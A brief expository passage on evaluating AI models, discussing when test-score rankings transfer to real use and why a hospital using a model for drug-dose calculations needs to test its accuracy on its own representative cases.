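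The case for ranking models by their test scores is strong when the test resembles the intended use, or when all the models can be given equal practice. It is weaker for closed models, because their developers may have prepared them for different tests. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 ranked in a different order on two sets of work tasks, so the ranking on one set was a poor guide to the ranking on the other.

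Some decisions also depend on more than how models rank. A hospital that wants a model to calculate drug doses needs to know whether the top-ranked one is reliable enough, and on which kinds of calculation, because it might still make dangerous mistakes. Testing the model's accuracy on a representative sample of the hospital's own calculations may be enough to find out, unless the hospital expects cases unlike those in the sample.
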